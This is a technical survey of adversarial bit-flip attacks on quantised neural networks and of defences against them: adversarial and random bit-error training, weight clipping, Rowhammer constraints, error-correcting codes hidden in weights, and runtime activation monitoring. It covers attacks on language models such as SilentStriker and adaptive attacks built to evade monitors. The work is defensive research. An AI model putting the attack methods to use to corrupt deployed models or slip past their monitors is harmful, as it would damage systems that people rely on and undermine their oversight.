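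minimise over w: E[ max over ṽ: L(f(x; Q⁻¹(ṽ)), y) ]

subject to: d_H(ṽ, v) ≤ ε, and d_H(ṽ_i, v_i) ≤ 1 for every i

- w is the list of floating-point weights in training, and v = Q(w) is its quantised form.
- E is the average over the training images x and their labels y.
- The other symbols mean the same as in the attack.

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a network of this size, so AdvBET approximates it with the projected-gradient attack. For each batch of images, it quantises the current weights, runs the attack and computes the gradient of the loss at the flipped weights. It then moves the original floating-point weights against that gradient, and the next batch starts with a new search for flips.

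As written, the formula lets the attacker choose different flips for every image. In practice, all the images in a batch share one set of flips, which is closer to a real attack, where every image passes through the same damaged weights.

Running an attack at every training step is feasible only if the attack is fast. Training on CIFAR-10 takes 250 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 98,000 steps. At the reported rate, ten iterations of the projected-gradient attack at each step would add 41 to 54 hours. Choosing 160 flips with BFA at each step would add 36 to 72 days. BFA's running time also grows with the number of flips allowed, while the projected-gradient attack's does not.

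The attack in training is much weaker than the one in evaluation. It runs once per batch for 10 iterations instead of 100, with a step size of 0.5, normalised gradients and no momentum. It is also untargeted, because attacking every possible target label at each step would take too much computation.

AdvBET introduces adversarial bit flips only once the loss without flips has fallen below 1.75. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so the attacks begin fairly early, once the network has learned something. Because these flips can raise the loss ten- or a hundredfold, Stutz and colleagues also limit the gradients to between −0.05 and 0.05. They still found that the attack's settings strongly affected whether training converged and how robust the network became.

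### Weight clipping

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −w_max and w_max during training by moving any weight outside this range to the nearer limit. The defended CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments on adversarial bit flips all use a w_max of 0.05. Normalisation layers multiply their outputs by a learned scale that normally starts at 1, which is above this limit. Stutz and colleagues therefore write the scale as 1 + α′ and clip only α′, so that a layer can still leave the size of its outputs unchanged.

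Clipping makes errors smaller, since flipping a sign bit moves a weight by about q_max. Smaller errors alone don't explain why clipping helps, because halving all the weights shrinks the errors and the useful values together and usually leaves the network's decisions unchanged.

Stutz and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to a conflict between clipping and the cross-entropy loss. The loss rewards high confidence, which requires large differences between the logits. Clipping keeps each weight small, so the network has to use more weights to produce those differences.

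For example, suppose a logit is the sum of ten inputs, all equal to 1, each multiplied by a weight. Without clipping, one weight of 0.5 and nine zeros give a logit of 0.5. With clipping at 0.05, the same logit requires all ten weights to be 0.05. Under the simple signed scheme, with q_max set to the largest weight, flipping the sign bit of the 0.5 weight changes its stored value from 127 to −1, and the logit falls to about zero. The same flip in one clipped weight lowers the logit only to about 0.45, so an attacker would need ten flips to do as much damage.

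Stutz and colleagues tested this account by rescaling trained networks and then flipping 1% of the bits at random. A network clipped at 0.1 had an error of 8.93%. When they enlarged its weights to the range of an undefended network, the error was 9.20%, so the benefit did not depend on small weights. Shrinking the undefended network's weights did not help either. Its error rose from 32.05% to 88.71%, which is puzzling, since rescaling should have made little difference. (The same table lists an error of 78.47% for the enlarged network at a flip rate of 0.1%. This is probably a misprint, because ten times as many flips gave only 9.20%.)

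Their other test used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The network then needs smaller logits, so clipping should put less pressure on it to use many weights. The next table shows the error after flipping 1% of the bits at random:

| Clipping limit | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.00% | 32.49% |
| 0.15 | 13.08% | 29.40% |
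| 0.1 | 8.93% | 10.59% |
| 0.05 | 7.18% | 7.30% |

Smoothing removes much of the benefit at the looser limits, as the explanation predicts, but makes almost no difference at 0.05, the limit used against selected flips. Perhaps such a tight limit forces the network to use many weights even at 90% confidence, but the result still gives little direct support for the explanation at that limit.

Comparisons with other training methods fit the account better. Weight decay, which also pulls weights towards zero, raised the undefended network's error from 32.05% to 37.58%. Dropout, which disables random neurons during training, lowered it only to 26.92%. All of this evidence comes from random flips, so it is only an inference that spreading a decision over more weights should also hinder an attacker who relies on finding a few unusually influential ones.

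Clipping reduces accuracy somewhat. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the error without bit flips from 5.44% to 7.10% and lowers the network's average confidence from 95.90% to 84.69%. If the limit is too tight, the network can no longer produce the logits it needs.

### Training on random flips

Random bit error training (RandBET) flips each bit with probability p at every training step and solves

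minimise over w: E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

where w̃ is the list of de-quantised weights after the random flips. The second term is the loss without flips, which helps keep the ordinary test error low. The reported AdvBET runs leave this term out once the attacks begin.

In their MLSys paper, Stutz and colleagues combined RandBET with robust quantisation and weight clipping to protect networks against low-voltage errors. For this to work, the flips have to change from step to step during training. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern covering 2.5% of the bits, its error on that pattern was 7.87%. When they applied only some of the same flips, covering 1% of the bits, the error rose to 14.14% because the network had adapted so closely to the full pattern.

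### Results on CIFAR-10

All the defended networks in the next table use clipping at 0.05. RandBET trains with p = 2%, and the AdvBET rows give the flip budget used in training. Each error with flips is the highest from 80 runs of the projected-gradient attack.

| Network | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
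| Clipping only | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| RandBET | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| AdvBET, budget 160 | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |
| AdvBET, budget 320 | 5.78% | 15.27% | 42.79% | 70.56% | 91.13% |
| AdvBET, budget 480 | 5.99% | 15.41% | 44.66% | 83.39% | 91.47% |
| AdvBET, targeted, budget 480 | 7.46% | 21.20% | 49.00% | 70.29% | 78.54% |

With 320 flips, the best AdvBET network misclassifies 26.22% of the images, compared with 91.18% for the undefended network. Its error rate is only 7.64 percentage points lower than RandBET's. The two perform about equally with 480 flips, and RandBET does slightly better with 160, the number used to train that AdvBET network. With 640 flips, both misclassify too many images to be of much use.

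Small gaps between these scores are hard to interpret, because the attack may have come closer to the true worst case on one network than on another. The results also do not include an AdvBET network without clipping, so they do not show how well AdvBET works by itself.

Doubling the training budget from 160 to 320 flips made the network less robust to an attack with 320 flips, raising its error under that attack from 26.22% to 42.79%. Stutz and colleagues suspect that training becomes too difficult, and that the network may lack the capacity to resist so many flips or may need a more sophisticated training scheme. The rise in error without flips, from 5.54% to 5.78% and then 5.99%, is consistent with this.

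AdvBET also helped against a limited number of flips on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. With 160 flips, clipping at 0.1 gave an error of 82.94%, which fell to 76.74% when RandBET was added and to 61.06% when AdvBET was added instead. With 240 flips, all three errors were above 96%. Without flips, RandBET raised the error from 37.42% to 42.30%, while AdvBET raised it only to 37.83%.

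### Why random flips help against an attacker

Training on random changes to images generally does not protect a classifier against carefully chosen ones. Stutz and colleagues therefore call RandBET's success counter-intuitive, and they point to the number of flips as an explanation. At p = 2%, each training step flips about 880,000 of the CIFAR-10 network's bits, including about 110,000 most significant bits, while an attacker with a budget of 320 makes about 2,750 times fewer flips. Learning to work despite so many random flips also gives the network some protection against a small number of carefully chosen ones.

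The first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights, so random training at 2% flips only about 35 of their most significant bits at each step. An attacker can make all 320 flips in that layer, roughly nine times as many. RandBET therefore exposes the network to plenty of scattered damage but little damage this concentrated, which may be why the network's error rises so steeply as the attacker's budget grows.

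The MNIST results show a similar pattern. RandBET flips 20% of the bits, or about 1.7 million, at each training step. The trained network's error is 10.13% with an attack budget of 80 flips, but 69.90% with 160. Its first convolutional layer has only 288 weights, so 160 flips can change more than half of them.

AdvBET can train a network on concentrated damage if the attack finds it. On CIFAR-10, adding AdvBET to clipping reduced the highest error caused by attacks on the first convolutional layer from 60.76% to 12.33%, which left the final layer most vulnerable. The short untargeted attack used in training was evidently enough to make the first layer more robust, even though longer searches over all layers had often missed the most damaging flips there.

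### Momentum and targeted attacks in training

Stutz and colleagues tested more versions of AdvBET on MNIST, but their two tables of results are inconsistent. For an untargeted attack with a training budget of 240, the main paper gives an error of 28.34% with 160 flips. The supplementary material gives 82.83% without momentum and 21.66% with it. The next table uses the supplementary figures because only they cover all nine versions. Every network uses clipping at 0.05.

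| Attack in training | Training budget | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips | 320 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, no momentum | 160 | 11.63% | 21.08% | 31.71% | 61.01% |
| Untargeted, no momentum | 240 | 66.92% | 82.83% | 85.12% | 87.98% |
| Untargeted, no momentum | 320 | 10.41% | 85.73% | 85.57% | 88.12% |
| Untargeted, momentum 0.9 | 160 | 10.37% | 86.12% | 84.83% | 87.28% |
| Untargeted, momentum 0.9 | 240 | 11.58% | 21.66% | 41.27% | 50.73% |
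| Untargeted, momentum 0.9 | 320 | 10.38% | 21.76% | 39.92% | 69.61% |
| Targeted | 160 | 10.54% | 21.41% | 29.72% | 49.77% |
| Targeted | 240 | 10.10% | 19.44% | 31.23% | 51.01% |
| Targeted | 320 | 10.51% | 19.72% | 31.28% | 50.77% |

With 160 flips, the errors fall into two groups, one around 20% and the other above 80%. Half of the untargeted versions are in the high-error group, with no clear relation to the training budget. Momentum changes which versions fail but does not prevent failure. Each combination of settings has only one result, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

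The targeted versions all succeeded. They drew a new target label at random in each iteration, which takes less computation than attacking all ten labels. With 160 flips, the best of them was less than two percentage points better than the best untargeted version, so their main advantage on MNIST seems to be reliability. They did not have that advantage on CIFAR-10, where the targeted network had the highest error without flips and, with 160 flips, did worse than clipping alone.

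Many of the lower scores are close to 10%, 20% or 30%, which would fit an attack that makes the network misclassify every image of one, two or three of the ten digits. Stutz and colleagues saw BFA raise the error in steps of about 10 percentage points as it pushed one class after another towards a constant label.

The scores in two rows cannot all be exact worst cases. For example, the version with momentum and a training budget of 160 has an error of 86.12% with 160 flips but 84.83% with 240. An attacker allowed 240 flips could make the same 160, so the search with the larger budget must have missed a more harmful set of flips.

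### Flips needed by BFA and the effect of normalisation

AdvBET trains on the same kind of attack that produces most of the scores above. BFA provides a different check. Stutz and colleagues counted how many flips it needed, on average over five runs, to raise the CIFAR-10 error to at least 90%:

| Network | Normalisation | Average number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Batch | 54 |
| Undefended | Group | 385 |
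| Clipping only | Batch | 213 |
| Clipping only | Group | 1,725 |
| RandBET | Group | 2,253 |
| AdvBET, budget 160 | Group | 2,187 |

By this measure too, AdvBET and RandBET perform about equally on CIFAR-10, and clipping provides most of the improvement. AdvBET has a clearer lead on MNIST, where BFA needed 1,403 flips against AdvBET and 754 against RandBET.

Switching from batch to group normalisation multiplies the number of flips the attack needs by about seven, without any special training. Stutz and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation is more vulnerable because it relies on statistics stored during training. If a flip doubles the values entering a normalisation layer, group normalisation measures their new spread and scales them back down. Batch normalisation still divides by the old spread, so the doubled values pass to the next layer.

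An experiment with random flips supports this explanation. With 0.5% of the bits flipped, an undefended network had an error of 52.52% with batch normalisation and 11.28% with group normalisation. Recomputing the batch statistics from the test images lowered the error with batch normalisation to 9.63%.

Group normalisation usually reduces accuracy. It raised the error with no bits flipped from 3.83% to 4.32% on the main network, and from 3.67% to 6.81% on the deeper ResNet-50.

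The projected-gradient attack raised the error of both the RandBET and AdvBET networks above 77% with 640 bit flips. The counts of around 2,000 flips come from untargeted BFA and are not the number an attacker needs.

### Earlier doubts and later methods

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether training on selected flips improves robustness. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors*, presented an early version of the min-max training and reported that it made networks significantly more robust. At about the same time, the designers of BFA and two colleagues argued that such training did not help. They instead proposed binarisation, which stores each weight as a single bit.

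Their binarised network withstood 541 bit flips from BFA, but the targeted version of the attack, T-BFA, later broke it with 35, according to Stutz and colleagues. The later AdvBET results show that the doubts about adversarial training were too strong, especially for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, though, most of the protection comes from weight clipping, and training with random flips can provide much of the rest.

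Recent work on robust training often tries to make the loss less sensitive to the weights without searching for harmful flips. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, add a penalty for curvature:

L_total = L + α · Tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight. α sets the strength of the penalty. The full matrix is too large to compute for a big network, so the method estimates the trace using random vectors with entries of +1 and −1. It also restricts the penalty to the largest eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

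They tested this on a small MNIST network with 21,840 weights and counted the weights where a single bit flip could lower accuracy by more than 10%. Ordinary training left 10,544 such weights, sharpness-aware minimisation (an established way to find flatter regions of the loss) left 10,621, and their method left 8,482. Across their experiments, attackers needed two to three times as many selected flips to do the same damage to networks trained with their method.

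These results are for 32-bit floating-point weights, in which a single flip can turn 0.002 into about 6.8 × 10³⁵. A flip changes an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, so the results are not comparable with those for AdvBET. Still, the existing methods barely reduced the number of vulnerable weights, which shows that flatness near the trained weights does not guarantee robustness to very large changes.

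*LEAN* (2026) also works through the loss, using it to shape how sensitivity is distributed among the weights. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) examines how well networks built from logic operations and lookup tables withstand flipped parameters. For large language models, where even one extra training run is expensive, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no training.

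## What the flip budget leaves out about real memory

The projected-gradient attack chooses which bits to flip, and its flip budget assumes that all 44 million bits of the CIFAR-10 network are equally easy to flip. On a real memory chip, an attacker can flip only some of them, and error correction may then undo the flips, depending on how they are distributed. Stutz and colleagues deliberately leave both facts out of their model.

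### Why only some memory cells flip

Rowhammer is the best-known way to flip bits from software. It works on DRAM, the main memory of most computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes each cell, usually every 64 milliseconds. Accessing one row of cells slightly disturbs the rows next to it, and a very large number of accesses in quick succession makes their charge leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips, even though no program has written to it.

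As with low-voltage errors, small differences between cells decide which ones fail, and the data stored around them matters too. Researchers who tested 129 DDR3 memory modules in 2014 found such flips in 110 of them, with up to one cell in 1,700 vulnerable. Newer memory includes countermeasures, but researchers have bypassed some of them. A vulnerable cell may also flip in only one direction, and one that can only lose a 1 is useless to an attacker who needs to turn a 0 into a 1.

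Rowhammer does not affect SRAM, the on-chip memory where low-power accelerators keep the weights they are using. Large models do not fit in SRAM, so their weights have to be stored in DRAM.

### A search restricted to flippable bits

DeepHammer, the attack by Yao and colleagues, restricts the search to bits that the target memory can flip. They ran it on a real machine whose DDR3 memory had about 600,000 flippable bits, roughly one in 57,000. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, between 2 and 24 flips reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. MobileNet-V2 needed the fewest and ResNet-18 the most, both on ImageNet.

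On this memory, the restriction barely increased the number of flips the attacker needed. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 took 21 flips, compared with 20 when the search could use any bit. The number of vulnerable cells mattered more. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment using random samples of the vulnerable cells they had found. With 1% of them, the attack reduced ResNet-20's accuracy to 15.75%, still above its 10% target. With 0.1%, it failed on ResNet-20 and fell short on VGG-16, but still succeeded on AlexNet and VGG-11.

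A rough estimate shows how many flips chosen without regard to the hardware would be possible in memory like this. To flip a particular bit, the attacker needs a cell that flips in the right direction and sits at the right one of the 32,768 positions in a 4-kilobyte page. If 600,000 vulnerable cells are spread evenly and half of them flip each way, about nine cells in the whole memory suit any given bit. With 1% as many vulnerable cells, only about 9% of bits have a suitable cell, so about 28 of the 320 flips selected by the projected-gradient attack would be possible. With 0.1% as many, fewer than 1% of bits have one, and about 3 of the flips would be possible. These estimates are generous because they ignore the limit of one flip per page.

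A search that takes the hardware into account from the start can do much better than one that discards impossible flips afterwards. Just under 1% of the CIFAR-10 network's bits is still about 400,000 bits, and there may be many damaging combinations among them. Similarly, when Yao and colleagues searched VGG-16 for ten rounds, each time excluding the bits from earlier rounds, the attack lost little of its strength. They concluded that protecting a small number of vulnerable bits may not work as a defence.

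### How strong an attacker to assume

Although Rowhammer could not flip every bit their attack selects, Stutz and colleagues argue that someone measuring robustness should still assume "a slightly stronger threat model than actually realistic". This provides a safety margin because the admissible set includes all flips that are possible on a particular chip and respect the flip budget and the per-weight limit. If nothing in the set does much damage, none of those flips will either. A test based on one chip's vulnerable cells would reveal little about the next chip and would miss attackers who use lasers or voltage glitches, which cause different patterns of errors.

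This argument holds for the true worst case, but the attack gives only a lower bound on it. Just as searches of a single layer sometimes beat searches of the whole network, a search confined to one chip's flippable bits could in principle beat the published score.

Assuming too strong an attacker can change which defence looks best. The highest error for the clipped CIFAR-10 network came from 320 flips in the first convolutional layer. With one flip per page, an attacker using Rowhammer could make only one or two flips in a layer that small. Much of AdvBET's measured advantage over clipping comes from protecting this layer, so AdvBET might help much less against Rowhammer alone than it did in these tests.

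Whether the assumed attacker is only "slightly" stronger depends on the memory. On the module that Yao and colleagues used, the attack needed one extra flip because of the hardware limits. On memory with a thousandth as many vulnerable cells, those limits stopped the attack on the same network. The assumption that the attacker knows the weights may be less important than it seems, since Abumandour and colleagues described an attack in November 2026 that reduces the accuracy of quantised networks to chance and doesn't require the attacker to know their parameters.

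### What error-correcting memory can repair

Many servers use error-correcting memory, which typically stores 8 check bits alongside each 64-bit word of data. The memory controller can use them to repair any single flipped bit in a word and detect, but not repair, any two. Three or more flips in one word may go unnoticed.

A word holds eight 8-bit weights, so the CIFAR-10 network fills about 687,000 words. Suppose an attacker flips 320 of the network's bits. If the flips are scattered at random, there is a 93% chance that they all land in different words, in which case the memory repairs every one. If they are all in the first convolutional layer, which fills only 216 words, some words must contain at least two. The Hamming distance is 320 in both cases, so the same flip budget allows an attack that the memory would undo completely and one that it could not.

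Random errors also defeat this kind of correction once they are frequent enough. Stutz and colleagues calculate that at an error rate of 1%, a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of containing two or more errors, which would affect about 93,000 words in the CIFAR-10 network. They conclude that common error-correcting codes are not enough for memory running at very low voltage, and add that an attacker could aim several flips at one word.

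### Check bits hidden in the weights

Stronger codes can repair more flips per word, but they need more check bits and therefore more memory. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra memory by hiding the check bits inside the weights. Their system, published in November 2026, works in four steps:

1. Flip random bits in one layer at a time and rank the layers by how much accuracy falls.
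2. In the most sensitive layers, compute check bits for the top few bits of each weight.
3. Write the check bits into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes do little harm.
4. Whenever the weights are loaded, read the check bits and repair the protected bits.

A codeword is a group of protected bits together with its check bits. A secret key determines how the check bits are hidden and which weights share a codeword. Attackers tend to pick weights that are close together, so the key assigns neighbouring weights to different codewords.

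To test this, Rahaman and colleagues used BFA's search to flip bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each codeword covered 24 weights and could repair four flips. They then compared two ways of grouping the weights, with exactly the same bits flipped:

| Flips | Weights that share a codeword | Codewords with more than four flips | Most flips in one codeword | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
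| 100 | Neighbours | 3 | 12 | 66.0% |
| 100 | Scattered by the key | 0 | 2 | 95.1% |
| 500 | Neighbours | 22 | 14 | 10.1% |
| 500 | Scattered by the key | 0 | 3 | 94.9% |

With 500 flips and neighbours grouped together, the network did no better than one with no protection. The scattered version recovered almost completely.

Scattering does not help weights that have no protection. On ImageNet, the system repaired every codeword in a ResNet-18 after 500 flips, but accuracy was still 1.5%. It had protected only about a tenth of the weights, and flips in the rest were enough to destroy the network's accuracy. The system cannot protect every weight, because the check bits no longer fit in the remaining layers once it protects more than about 48% of the model.

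Rahaman and colleagues also tested the repair against random and burst errors, T-BFA, and two attacks on language models, AttentionBreaker and SilentStriker. T-BFA's success rate fell from 93–98% to 0–8%. SilentStriker used 160 flips to lower the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 70.0% to 37.0%, and the repair restored it to 70.0%. An attacker who knew how the code worked but lacked the key did no lasting damage to a small language model with up to 1,300 errors, though one who had the key could overload codewords again.

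The main results for random errors assume that no errors hit the layers holding the check bits, but an attacker would have no reason to spare those layers. With 12% of bits flipped in only the protected layers, the ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had 93.1% accuracy. With the same error rate in the check-bit layers too, accuracy was 89.3%.

The tests do not include the projected-gradient attack, but its limit on flips per weight lets us partly predict the result. In the version for language models, a codeword covers 12 weights and can repair 12 flips. An attacker limited to one flip per weight cannot exceed that number without also flipping check bits, so any damage would have to come through the check bits or the unprotected layers. Allowing two flips per weight would remove this guarantee. The per-weight limit weakens the attack only slightly on ordinary memory, but it could determine whether the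 attack works on memory protected by this code.

### Monitoring a network while it runs

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, argue that error correction is the wrong tool against a determined attacker because its cost rises with the number of flips it has to repair. For a standard family of codes, they estimate the extra memory, as a fraction of the original, as

r ≈ (k_pro / k_total) · t · log₂(n) / k

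- k_pro / k_total is the share of the weight bits that the code protects.
- t is the number of flips it can repair in each codeword.
- n is the length of a codeword, and k is the number of data bits in it.

Doubling t doubles the overhead. Their alternative, from October 2026, monitors the network's activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. Counters built into the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values close to zero, and a small classifier compares these statistics with a profile of the undamaged network. The overhead of this method does not depend on how many bits the attacker flips.

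If the classifier raises an alarm, the system finds the layers whose statistics have shifted most and looks for unusual weights there. For a weight w it computes

z = (w − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's original weights. If the absolute value of z is above a threshold, the system resets the weight to μ. This worked far better on image classifiers than on language models:

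| Network | Flips | Accuracy before | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the poor recovery of language models to errors that build up over many layers, and to the fact that a layer's mean is not the weight's original value. Flipped sign bits in large weights were also hard to repair. After 100 such flips, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 recovered only from 29.3% to 46.9%. (Another table in the paper gives 94.1% after recovery for what appears to be the same attack. That is higher than the network's original accuracy of 93.1%, so the column probably measures something else.)

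The repair rule may also work poorly with weight clipping. If a layer's weights were spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, their standard deviation would be about 0.029, and no value in that range could have a z-score beyond ±1.73. A flipped 8-bit weight stays within the range, so it might not stand out.

Detection was more reliable than repair. It reached 98% on image classifiers and between 74% and 95% on language models. The tests covered random flips, BFA and related searches, sign flips in large weights, and an adaptive attack designed to keep the activations looking normal, but not the projected-gradient attack. The system detected the adaptive attack at least 93.8% of the time. It is estimated to add under 3% to energy use, under 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time. However, these estimates do not describe the same detector as the detection rates, because they are for a much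 smaller classifier designed for the chip, while the detection rates come from a larger set of classifiers running in software.

### Finding the damage in a language model

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, start from a language model that is already damaged and try to find out where. A language model consists of a few dozen blocks, each of which adds something to the values it receives. If h_i is the input to block i and F_i(h_i) is what the block adds, its output is

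h_(i+1) = h_i + α_i · F_i(h_i)

with α_i normally equal to 1. The method changes α_i for one block at a time, to values between 0.6 and 1.4, and measures how much the loss changes. A healthy block causes little change. A damaged block causes a lot, and the loss typically falls when α_i is reduced, because the damaged block then has less influence.

Setting α_i to 0 for the damaged block removes its contribution. On MMLU, a single flip lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 61% to 3.2%, and removing the block raised it to 51%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 69% to 3.9% and recovered to 56%. A model can lose one block without much harm because neighbouring blocks have similar functions.

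If a clean copy of the model is available, the method compares the two models block by block, narrows the search to a few groups of weights and restores the original weights. This returned accuracy to its original level in every test. For a model with 16 blocks, it needed about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

Karamat and colleagues chose their flips only with GenBFA, the search method used in AttentionBreaker. Most of their tests used a single flip, and some damaged two blocks. They did not test the projected-gradient attack, which could spread hundreds of flips over many blocks. If it did, and there were no clean copy, removing every damaged block might do as much harm as the flips.
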